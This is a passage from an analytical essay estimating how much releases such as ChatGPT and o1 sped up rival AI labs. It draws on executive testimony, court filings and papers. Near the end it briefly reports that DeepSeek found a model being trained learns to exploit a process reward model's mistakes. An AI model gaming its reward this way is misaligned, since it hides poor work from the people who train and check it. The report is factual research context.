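Christiano then guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. This roughly matches simple arithmetic. If progress were proportional to spending, spending 2–5% more for a year would add one to two and a half weeks of progress, and diminishing returns would reduce this. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

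Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go much more directly toward AGI than most AI investment, and allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far more intense. Neither had data that could decide between the estimates, and both were writing within months of the launch, before anyone could see how large the investment boom would become.

Both estimates are about when the whole field reaches AGI, and neither measures how much time ChatGPT saved Google, which already had a working chatbot. Suppose a leading lab will reach some ability in month 24, whatever its competitors do. A rival would reach it in month 36 on its own, but the leader's demonstrations help it get there in month 27. The demonstrations save the rival nine months, but the field still first reaches the ability in month 24.

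A rival that catches up can speed up the field if it then makes discoveries the leader would not have made. Suppose a company does a fifth of the field's research, and a demonstration saves it six months. If all the extra work were new, the field would gain a fifth of six months, or about five weeks. If three-quarters of it repeated the leader's work, the field would gain little more than one week. Cottier's estimate of six months for a rival is therefore compatible with Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for the field, although they concern different releases.

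The field's time matters more for judging how long society has to prepare for AGI, while the rival's time matters more for judging the risk that several companies will cut corners in a close race. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano suggested that the number of new people entering the field might matter more than a few weeks' difference in timelines. Habryka's greatest concern was likewise that ChatGPT had brought in more competitors.

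### Newer figures

The most similar estimates from 2026 concern Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, a figure comparable to Cottier's 11 months for GPT-3. As with GPT-3, calculating how much time a rival saved requires subtracting the time it took to catch up. If a company would otherwise have reached Mythos's level on trend, seven months later, but got there in three, it saved four months. Logan Graham's forecast that other companies would need six to 18 months is an estimate of the release gap. Neither figure includes a date when a particular rival would have reached that level without Mythos's release.

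People also often cite the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones, which the UK AI Security Institute puts at four to ten months, depending on the evaluation. But a lag of a given length is consistent with a demonstration effect of almost any size.

The follower equation from *Agreements Have a Clock* shows why. Suppose the leader advances at a constant speed and the follower's own research at a share $s$ of that speed, while learning from the leader closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month. The gap stops changing once the learning exactly makes up for the follower's slower research, at which point

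$$\text{lag in months} = \frac{1-s}{\delta}.$$

Three very different followers can have the same five-month lag.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of the gap closed by learning each month | Lag | Lag after a year without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 5 months | 6.2 months |
| 50% | 10% | 5 months | 11 months |
| 0% | 20% | 5 months | 17 months |

If the leader suddenly became impossible to learn from, the first follower would hardly notice, and the last would stop advancing altogether.

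A shrinking lag also has several possible explanations. The follower may be learning more from the leader, or it may have bought more chips. The leader may also have started keeping its best models private for longer, which makes the public lag look shorter while the true lag stays the same. OpenAI probably had GPT-3 for seven months before it published the paper, and outsiders comparing public models could not have counted those months.

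## Documents and testimony on ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA

Project leaders sometimes say when they would have released a product if a rival hadn't gone first, which a trend line can't show. In October 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited OpenAI with releasing a chatbot first and said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own "maybe a few months down the line", NDTV reported. But Pichai was speaking for a company that many people thought had missed its chance, so we need to check his remark against what Google did at the time.

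Process tracing tests a causal claim against dated documents, decisions and testimony within a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) distinguishes four tests by how passing or failing each one affects an explanation. The examples in the last column apply the tests to the claim that ChatGPT sped up Google's chatbot.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
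|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | A Google manager remembers being surprised by ChatGPT |
| Hoop | Still possible | Eliminated | Google changed some plan after ChatGPT came out |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely | A memo orders staff to respond to ChatGPT |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A schedule from just before ChatGPT gives a later launch date than the real one |

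Collier warns against taking the categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum recommends newer methods that treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. In these methods, a piece of evidence $E$ multiplies the odds of an explanation by

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{explanation true})}{P(E \mid \text{explanation false})}.$$

To use invented percentages, suppose a memo ordering a response to ChatGPT had a 60% chance of surfacing if ChatGPT sped Google up and a 5% chance if it didn't. Finding the memo would then multiply the odds of a speed-up by 12. Now suppose executives would deny rushing a product 90% of the time if they had rushed it and 99% of the time if they hadn't. A denial would lower the odds that they rushed by only about 9%, so even a true denial can be nearly useless as evidence.

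The method's main weakness in the case of AI labs is that executives gain from saying "we had it first", which protects their reputation as leaders, and "we were not rushed", which protects the product. The most useful testimony either dates from before the speaker had anything to excuse or hurts the speaker's own side.

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started a chatbot as a side project, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Fox Business. Google described the chatbot, called Meena, in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted to give at least some outsiders access, as OpenAI had done with its earlier model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said that Google's leaders refused because Meena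 didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

Noam Shazeer, who had helped to invent the transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. In May 2021 Pichai presented two recorded conversations with it at Google's annual conference. LaMDA answered as Pluto in one and as a paper airplane in the other. This public demonstration came 18 months before ChatGPT's release, and its date can be confirmed without relying on anyone's memory.

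De Freitas and Shazeer also asked Google to add LaMDA to Google Assistant and to release a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives wouldn't approve the demo. Although Pichai personally asked them to stay, both left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character. Their departure is better evidence than a later boast, because they gave up senior jobs at Google to launch something similar.

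In August 2022 Google let consumers try a limited version of LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, told the Journal that Google had also been demonstrating search products with AI-written answers internally since early 2022.

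Witnesses disagree about how good LaMDA was. ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who worked at Google and later ran Microsoft's AI business, called it "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT". He recalled that about half the people at Google were skeptics who thought it would never be safe and would undermine the search business. A Google spokesman told the Journal that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI's underlying technology wasn't necessarily better, but he told the Post that OpenAI had a real advantage because the public had been giving it feedback on its models for two years. Google had much less of this feedback because it had kept its models mostly internal.

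Much of the evidence that Google was close to a full release comes from Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had tested LaMDA for bias. Google fired him in the summer of 2022 after he publicly claimed that it was sentient. His accounts give different release dates. The Journal cites him as saying that Google considered a release for May 2022, and the Post cites him as saying that it planned to open LaMDA fully at the end of that year. In April 2023 he told Futurism that Google had been on the verge of releasing something in the fall of 2022 but dropped it, partly because of safety concerns he had raised.

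All three accounts are consistent with a single plan that was repeatedly delayed. But Lemoine left months before the end of 2022, so he could know at most what Google intended that summer. He also told Futurism that OpenAI hadn't changed Google's course at all, but ChatGPT came out after he left, so he had no inside knowledge of its effect on Google.

Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, provides better evidence of the company's plans that autumn because he spoke to the Associated Press four weeks before ChatGPT's launch, when he had no late product to excuse. O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, quotes his reply to the idea of letting people generate material in bulk without controls: "no, not at this stage." He didn't rule out a restricted release, but the remark is hard to reconcile with a plan to open LaMDA to everybody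 within eight weeks.

### Code red

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. ITPro reports that by December Google was in a "code red" and Pichai was reassigning whole departments to AI. Executives called founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in for emergency meetings, according to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia. The Post, citing the New York Times, said Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its safety reviews.

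In January 2023 Google ordered employees to speed up work on a ChatGPT competitor, and they intensively tested a chatbot called Apprentice Bard. O'Brien quotes an internal memo, first reported by CNBC, in which Google asked one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Google gave its team 100 days to build a rival, according to Quartz's summary of a Wired investigation based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees.

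Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, but opened it only to what it called trusted testers. At a staff meeting in early March, an employee asked about the first demonstration, when Bard made a mistake about a space telescope and Google's shares then fell. Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, replied that "Bard has not launched", according to Fortune (2023). Bard opened to the public on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. If the 100 days ended on that date, they started around December 11.

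The memo is close to a smoking gun because it names ChatGPT as the reason for the order and was not written for the public or a court. Google also reassigned staff and shortened reviews, so the claim that ChatGPT changed its plans passes the hoop test. None of this evidence shows when Google would have launched without ChatGPT.

Meta released a chatbot called Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later called it boring "because it was made safe". Blenderbot showed Google that a large competitor was willing to release a chatbot to the public, but there is no sign that it caused an emergency at Google. ChatGPT, by contrast, gained more than a million users in five days. Google's engineers already knew that chatbots were feasible, so the important news was probably how much people wanted one.

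ChatGPT also showed how many mistakes the public would tolerate. Soon after its launch, Pichai and Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company had similar capabilities but that moving too fast would be a major "reputational risk". In 2025, Pichai said that ChatGPT's launch had excited him because "I knew the window had shifted", according to The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously*. The reaction to Bard's telescope mistake suggests that tolerance for mistakes had increased less for Google than for OpenAI.

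### The counterfactual in court

In the autumn of 2023, lawyers argued about much the same counterfactual at a federal trial in Washington. The US Justice Department accused Google of illegally protecting its monopoly in online search, and needed to show that consumers had suffered. One way was to prove that Google had held back a better product. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) describes the department's theory that Google was well ahead in generative AI but feared that releasing it would threaten search. Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into Bing, and the department took the speed of Google's response as proof that it had been holding back.

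The minimum-build-time test applies here too, since 100 days is far too short to build such a chatbot from nothing. The test can't show why Google had waited. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, testified that it was "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of concerns about false and toxic answers. He said Google was developing it gradually and "keeping it behind the covers".

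Both sides therefore agreed that Google had the technology but disagreed about its motive. The testimony is stronger evidence than the same claim in a speech to investors, because claiming an early lead usually helps Google, but here it helped the government's case. Raghavan's admission wasn't entirely against Google's interests, though, since its defense that it had waited for safety reasons also depended on having had the technology.

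Government lawyer David Dahlquist also suggested to Reid that Google had rushed Bard to beat Microsoft. "I don't think you can make that conclusion," she said (Bloomberg Law, *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft*, 2023). She explained that Microsoft's announcement had also contained several errors, and that Google had hesitated to put the technology forward because it was new and made mistakes (Verdict, 2023).

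The denial alone is weak evidence, and other evidence points the other way. Managers told the Bard team to work at "Bard speed", meaning much faster than usual, according to Victor in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*. Sissie Hsiao, the executive responsible for Bard, told Wired that Google wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Google came close to admitting that outside events had lowered its standard for a first release when it told the Journal in March 2023 that, because of all the excitement, it had wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect.

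Reid may still have been right about the finished product. Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and the journalist Martin Peers thought this was "surely no coincidence" (*What Google's AI Catch-Up Reveals*). But Google tested Bard for another six weeks before opening it to the public. It could have timed the announcement to upstage Microsoft and still delayed the launch until its engineers were satisfied.

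The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), which sets out what the government wanted the judge to conclude, treats February 6 as Bard's launch. It cites Reid's testimony for most of the dates but gives no citation for its causal claim that competitive pressure "forced Google to modify its business plans".

ChatGPT probably prompted the project, while Microsoft's presentation of the new Bing in February best explains why Google announced Bard on that particular Monday. Reports put Google's code red in December, before that presentation and before Microsoft and OpenAI extended their partnership in January. At trial, however, the government argued that the code red followed the news of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing.

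A product schedule from October 2022 would be much better evidence of Google's launch plans than any of this testimony. If Google's employees discussed one in chat messages, those messages may be gone. The Justice Department alleges in the same filing that for 15 years, starting in 2008, Google set many employee chats to disappear after 24 hours by default. So the absence of such a schedule from the public record is poor evidence that Google had no launch planned.

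### Claude and the decision to launch ChatGPT

ChatGPT may have been a response to a rival. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 but didn't release it. It later said it had wanted to do safety research first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumors in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and ordered employees to produce one as quickly as possible, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in a June 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by Inside Retail. One of them remembered the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out about two weeks later.

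Before those two weeks, some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. OpenAI's leaders had at one point considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. If they would otherwise have done so, the rumors brought the launch forward by 104 days.

Anthropic had not publicly demonstrated Claude, and Altman's staff already knew that a chatbot was possible. They had no sales figures for Claude from which to infer demand, only a reason to fear coming second. A lab can therefore speed up its competitors' launches even if it keeps a model secret, as long as word gets out that the model exists.

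The Reuters account relies on anonymous sources describing events from three and a half years earlier, but it is credible, partly because it doesn't flatter OpenAI. It portrays the industry's most successful product launch as a hurried reaction to a smaller competitor. The March date is less certain than the claim that OpenAI hurried, because "considered at one point" doesn't establish that there was a plan. OpenAI could have released Schulman's interface on its own in January or delayed the whole project until summer.

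Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had held Claude back because it feared starting an arms race. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic released the model after somebody else had started one, but that "probably the world gained a few months". He added that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

The timeline fits Anthropic's claim of restraint, though the claim is also good publicity for a company that advertises its concern for safety. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, about a year after training the first version, and a company that wanted only to be first would have launched sooner. Amodei's "few months" is harder to check because it depends on when Anthropic could have launched.

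If the Reuters account is right, the leak also shortened the delay created by Anthropic's silence. If Anthropic could have released Claude at the end of August 2022, its decision to wait postponed the first hit chatbot by three months, until ChatGPT. If no rumor had reached Altman and OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, the postponement would have been six and a half months. On these assumptions, the rumor removed three and a half months of delay, slightly more than the three months gained by secrecy.

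### Technique, commitment and launch

The evidence strongly favors parallel discovery of the technique. Google had a working conversational model by May 2021 and Anthropic had one in early 2022, so neither can have learned from ChatGPT that one was possible. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used Google's transformer, and GPT-3 may have sped up Google's work on larger models. The evidence for parallel discovery is weaker for a chatbot reliable enough to give to millions of people. Pichai said in 2025 that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out, and engineers may have fixed some of them sooner because of the code red.

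ChatGPT very probably made Google more committed to releasing a chatbot. Google had funded LaMDA's development for years, but before November 2022 its leaders had repeatedly declined to turn it into a general public product. Within about two months of ChatGPT's launch, they had moved staff, shortened reviews and ordered a response to ChatGPT by name. The evidence of a similar change at OpenAI after the rumors about Claude is only moderately strong, because it comes entirely from anonymous recollection.

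There is also strong evidence of an effect on Google's launch, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. The table compares four possible dates with March 21, 2023, when Google actually opened Bard to the public.

| What Google would have done without ChatGPT in November 2022 | Counterfactual opening | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Launched three months after that date | End of February 2023 | −3 weeks |
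| Launched six months after that date | End of May 2023 | 10 weeks |
| Responded in 111 days to an OpenAI assistant released with GPT-4 | Early July 2023 | 15 weeks |
| Waited an extra year | March 2024 | 12 months |

The first two rows are both reasonable readings of Pichai's "a few months". The shorter reading implies that ChatGPT delayed Google's chatbot, which is hard to believe because Google had just reorganized itself to launch one faster. Pichai either meant a longer period or remembered Google's plans as more advanced than they were.

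The 15 weeks in the third row refers only to the time Google saved because OpenAI launched in November instead of March. As with any postponed release, that figure is a maximum. It doesn't conflict with Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks, which was for the whole field.

If no company had launched a popular chatbot, Google might have waited much longer to release its own. It had declined to release Meena in 2020 and later to demo LaMDA publicly, and if Lemoine is right, it also abandoned a release planned for 2022. Ghahramani was still arguing for caution four weeks before ChatGPT's release. The limited test in AI Test Kitchen suggests Google was slowly widening public access, so a wait of several years seems unlikely. But other companies were preparing chatbots, and Google would probably have had to respond to one of them within the year.

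Amodei's account implies that ChatGPT affected only the launch of Claude. Claude was already working, and Anthropic was waiting for somebody else to release a chatbot first. Claude came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, but that gap doesn't measure how long Anthropic needed to learn how to build a chatbot.

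## Reasoning models before and after OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's main rivals already had working chatbots when ChatGPT came out, so that case mostly shows how a demonstration changes launch dates. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a better test of whether a demonstration can speed up research, because no other lab had publicly shown anything quite like it.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, its existing GPT-4o model solved 12% of the problems, o1-preview 45% and the full o1 74%. Accuracy rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute it spent on reinforcement learning, and it also rose when the model got more compute to think before answering. A developer could therefore get better answers by letting a model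 think longer, without training a bigger one.

OpenAI didn't disclose its training algorithm or data, and users saw only a summary of the chain of thought. The company's reasons for hiding the full chain included "competitive advantage", user experience and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. But rivals learned more than the fact that a reasoning model was possible, because OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought and published eight full examples of it. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, an outsider's attempt to infer the method, starts from those few sentences about reinforcement learning and calls its success "a big deal". A lab that had been trying several approaches to reasoning could now concentrate on one.

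### What Google and DeepSeek already had

Google had pioneered chain-of-thought prompting, and in July 2024 its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four of that year's six Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Working on Reasoning AI, Chasing OpenAI’s Efforts*.

In August 2024, a month before o1, a team that included Google DeepMind researchers published a study of how best to use extra compute when a model answers a question. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that adapting the method to the difficulty of each question was more than four times as efficient as having the model write many answers and picking the best. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, the extra compute let it outperform a model 14 times as large. So people at Google already knew that more compute at answering time could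 improve results, which was half of what OpenAI's charts showed. Their paper did not include the other half, that large-scale reinforcement learning would keep improving a long chain of thought.

DeepSeek had a cheap way to do the reinforcement learning. In early 2024 its researchers published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, describes in detail. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

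$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. If four are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other twelve earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually of similar size, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead.

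By the end of August 2024, anyone could read about chains of thought, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and the benefits of using more compute to answer a question. Merton expected multiple discovery under these conditions. Other labs had read the same papers, but OpenAI was the first to show publicly that the combination worked at scale.

### Three followers in 130 days

| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview |
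|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Moonshot AI's k0-math | 50–79 |
| November 20, 2024 | Preview of DeepSeek's R1 | 69 |
| December 19, 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | 130 |

Three labs had released some kind of reasoning model within 98 days. If each had been working independently and needed two years on average, the chance of all three finishing in that time would be only 0.2%. But this calculation includes only labs that turned out to be fast. If ten labs were capable of building such a model, the chance of at least three finishing within 98 days would be 12%, and higher if they needed less than two years on average. The cluster is therefore only weak evidence that something sped these labs up.

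A demonstration can be a common cause of similar releases by several followers. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their models on the same day, and neither could have copied the other in a few hours. Part of the coincidence may be explained by both having seen o1 on the same day in September. The Lunar New Year holiday was also about to begin, and Chinese companies often try to finish projects before it.

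The minimum-build-time test is little help with reasoning models because a lab that already has a strong base model can add reasoning quickly. Turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, compared with about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Gaps of 69 to 130 days are long enough for a well-prepared lab to have begun after September 12, so we need evidence from inside these labs to know whether they did.

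### When Google committed

The most useful evidence is an April 2025 interview with Jack Rae, who led Google's technical work on "thinking", the company's name for this kind of reasoning. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, Rae said that for at least a year Google had relied increasingly on reinforcement learning to improve its Gemini models' reasoning, rewarding them for answers that software could check. He said Google had shipped models trained this way before the work on thinking began.

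But Google did not assemble groups to work specifically on thinking and compute at answering time until "September, October time" of 2024. Within about a month they had what Rae called modeling breakthroughs, and in December they shipped an experimental model, Flash Thinking.

Google therefore did shift staff, as a demonstration effect requires, and at about the right time. Suppose, to use invented percentages again, that without o1 Google would have been equally likely to form the groups at any time within a year. Its chance of forming them in September or October would be about 17%. If o1 prompted the decision, that chance might be 80%. Rae's dates would then multiply the odds that o1 was the reason by almost five. They aren't conclusive, because the groups could have started in the first days of September, before o1 came out. The success of AlphaProof in July or the August paper could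 also have persuaded Google's leaders.

The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked Rae why so many labs had developed similar models at once. Without naming o1, Rae answered that people quickly notice even "very small bits of information" about how a model is improving, and that many researchers then move into the new area. This describes a demonstration effect. But Rae also called thinking a natural extension of what Google was already doing, and said its researchers had some initial results. He saw steady progress that eventually became good enough for outsiders to notice, rather than a single breakthrough.

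Rae benefits from presenting Google's work as its own natural progress, so that part of his account deserves somewhat less weight. He is more credible when he says that Google set up its dedicated groups around the time of OpenAI's release, because an executive who wanted to show that Google had not followed OpenAI would be unlikely to volunteer that.

Rae also recalled that in 2024, reinforcement learning alone led Google's model to correct itself and explore different ideas while thinking. The team had hoped for this but "didn't really know if it was possible" until its own experiments showed it. It is unclear whether those experiments came before OpenAI announced o1 on September 12. If they did, Google discovered an important part of the technique independently. If they came afterward, the team still had doubts after the announcement, even though OpenAI had said that o1 learned to correct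 its mistakes through reinforcement learning. In that case, the announcement could still have prompted the experiments.

### Does Bloomberg's report agree?

On October 2, 2024, twenty days after o1-preview came out, Bloomberg reported that several teams at Google had been making progress on reasoning software "in recent months". Its sources were anonymous people with knowledge of the work. If they were right, some of the work must have started before o1. This seems to contradict Rae, who dated the groups to September or October.

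The accounts are consistent if Google had several small efforts during the summer and combined or enlarged them in the autumn. Rae's mention of initial results supports this reading. In that case, Google began research on reasoning before o1 but committed to it in earnest around the time o1 appeared.

The two accounts may describe somewhat different techniques, though. Two of Bloomberg's sources said Google was using chain-of-thought prompting, in which the software considers several related prompts and then summarizes the best response. A developer can do this with an existing model, whereas Rae was talking about using reinforcement learning to train a model to think. Months of progress on prompting would have given Google useful experience, but less of a head start than Bloomberg's report suggests.

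Bloomberg's sources also had a reason to stress how long Google had been working on reasoning models, since OpenAI had just publicly overtaken it. One of them said some people at DeepMind worried that they had fallen behind. But employees were less concerned than they had been after ChatGPT, because Google had since shown some of its own work. So o1 alarmed Google much less than ChatGPT had, though Google could have reorganized its research in response without a company-wide emergency.

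### How much time Google saved

To estimate the time saved, we have to guess what Google would have done without o1. If the dedicated groups started on October 1, they took 79 days to ship a model. The table compares four possibilities, two of which assume that the earlier teams had a quarter of the new groups' staff and compute.

| Without o1, Google would have | First release | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
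| Formed the same groups on the same date | December 19, 2024 | None |
| Kept its smaller teams, with progress growing as the square root of effort | Early March 2025 | 2.6 months |
| Formed the groups three months later | Mid-March 2025 | 3 months |
| Kept its smaller teams, with progress proportional to effort | Mid-August 2025 | 8 months |

The evidence is compatible with anything from no time saved to about eight months. The upper figure assumes that the earlier teams had a quarter of the resources, which is only a guess. If they had a tenth, and progress was proportional to effort, Google would have needed more than two years. That seems unlikely, because Google was already using more reinforcement learning with each release, and its researchers had just published evidence that thinking longer helps. Its leaders would probably have noticed the opportunity within months. A saving of two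 or three months seems most plausible.

The estimate is lower than Cottier's six months for GPT-3, which makes sense because Google was better prepared this time. It was already running reinforcement learning at scale, which Rae said made it easy to start exploring the new area.

Any time that o1 saved Google may partly reflect an earlier launch rather than faster research. Google labeled Flash Thinking experimental, and Rae said that the first version's thoughts often followed a template and that his team had hoped for something more natural. A company with no competitor in the market might have spent another month or two fixing this.

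### Moonshot's change of direction

Like Google, Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, appears to have changed its priorities. It had built its reputation on long context, meaning a model's ability to take in very long texts at once. In the first of the *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, from around the beginning of 2024, the interviewers sum up the founder's views as "Lossless long context is everything." Yang wanted each user's whole conversation history to fit into the model's memory, so that the model could adapt to that user.

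In the weeks after o1 came out, Moonshot released a version of its chatbot that it said could "think and reflect", according to Jiang's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*. In November it released k0-math, a mathematics model. On two tests, k0-math reached 90% and 83% of the best scores of o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller, cheaper version of o1. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* describes Yang as a former champion of computing power and parameter growth who had turned toward reasoning and reinforcement learning. Moonshot released k1 in December and k1.5 in January, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi hard against the full-blooded version o1 of multimodal* (2025).

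This looks like a demonstration effect on commitment, and a stronger one than Google's, since Moonshot had publicly bet on something else. But in an earlier interview, Yang had said that models could fairly easily generate their own training data in limited areas such as mathematics and programming. He had also predicted that by 2026 companies might use far more compute to run models than to train them, mostly to produce such data. So he already had a reason to move toward reasoning eventually, even if o1 determined when he did.

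Moonshot's earlier work on long text also helped, because a model that reasons at length has to keep track of everything it has written. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its model's responses during training, to about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model's accuracy rose sharply. Moonshot may have moved quickly partly because it had already spent a year on long text for other reasons. Its release of k0-math within 79 days of o1-preview therefore doesn't show that a lab without this experience could have done the same.

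### A team that began with the announcement

All three companies had relevant work under way before September 12. For comparison, *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to replicate o1 by academics at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere who began only when they heard the news. They kept a record of their first 26 days, from September 12 to October 8.

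The team began with the eight chains of thought that OpenAI had published. They counted words and found that "wait" and "alternatively" often marked the places where o1 reconsidered. They also asked two doctoral students in mathematics to work out the structure of its reasoning. They concluded that a model should learn from the whole process of solving a problem, including wrong turns and corrections, not only from a direct path to the answer. A model trained on just 327 examples of this kind scored about eight percentage points higher on a set of mathematics problems than one trained on direct solutions.

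So an announcement and a few examples were enough for a team to get an encouraging result within a month. Rae's groups took about as long, so their speed alone doesn't prove that Google had a head start. But the academics had improved a small model on one test, while Google was about to release a model to the public.

We can't attribute the whole difference to Google's earlier research, because Google also had far more chips and engineers. The academics also wanted to document their attempt for others rather than match o1, which they considered extremely difficult with so little information. A fairer comparison would be with a company as rich as Google that had never used reinforcement learning on language models, but there may not have been one.

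The academics' record is better evidence of how much OpenAI's announcement left open. They tried four ways to produce long chains of thought: searching a tree of possible steps, letting a model propose and criticize its own steps, having two models debate, and asking people to write down their full reasoning. The tree search relied on a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek avoided such models for reasoning tasks because it found that the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Instead, it rewarded only correct final answers and the required format. A team that knew only what OpenAI had disclosed could easily spend months on a more complicated approach than it needed.

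### How distillation confuses the dates

For their second report, the academics took a shortcut. They asked o1-mini to expand its visible summaries into something like the hidden chains of thought, then trained another model, Qwen-72B, on the results. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, reports that the trained model did better than o1-preview on the AIME. But o1-mini also beats o1-preview on that exam, so the result doesn't show that Qwen-72B surpassed the model that produced its training data.

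The university team could not have used this method before OpenAI released o1-mini, so it would be misleading to conclude from the scores alone that the team had caught up with OpenAI in about three months. Without o1-mini, the team would have had to wait until somebody else released a reasoning model to learn from, or until it got its own method to work. The release therefore saved the team a lot of time, but mainly by supplying training material, so very little of that saving is a demonstration effect in the strict sense.

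When a follower could have used o1, its model's release date and benchmark score can't show whether the model learned from o1's outputs, whether its developers only heard about o1, or whether they would have finished on the same day without it. Of the three, Google is the easiest case in which to rule out copying, because it had its own reinforcement learning program and no public evidence suggests it copied OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek is the hardest, because OpenAI accused it of doing so.

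### What "independently" means for DeepSeek

In late January 2025 OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew OpenAI's unpublished method, so he was well placed to recognize the same ideas in DeepSeek's paper. He also credited a competitor when OpenAI had little reason to be generous. But he was claiming that OpenAI had the ideas first, and he had no special knowledge of how or when DeepSeek's researchers had reached them.

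After September 12, 2024, any AI researcher working on reasoning models at a serious lab would have heard of o1. Chen may have meant that DeepSeek worked out the method itself, since OpenAI had kept it secret. The demonstration effect could still have been large, because a team can work out every detail of a method alone after starting only because a competitor showed that it was worth looking for. To call R1 a parallel discovery in the strict sense, we would need evidence that DeepSeek had the central ideas before o1 came out.

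GRPO passes that test because it was public months earlier. The central finding of *DeepSeek-R1* is harder to date. DeepSeek trained its base model with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the AIME score of this version, called R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check and revise its own work. The paper credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with first showing that rewarding correct answers could produce long chains of thought, but it gives no date. This was a parallel discovery if they saw it in August 2024, but if they saw it in October, they may have been looking for it because of o1.

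Some people also doubted that DeepSeek had worked out the method alone. In the same week as Chen's statement, OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have used its work (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, went further, saying that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). Both had an interest in making these claims, which made a Chinese competitor's success look less impressive.

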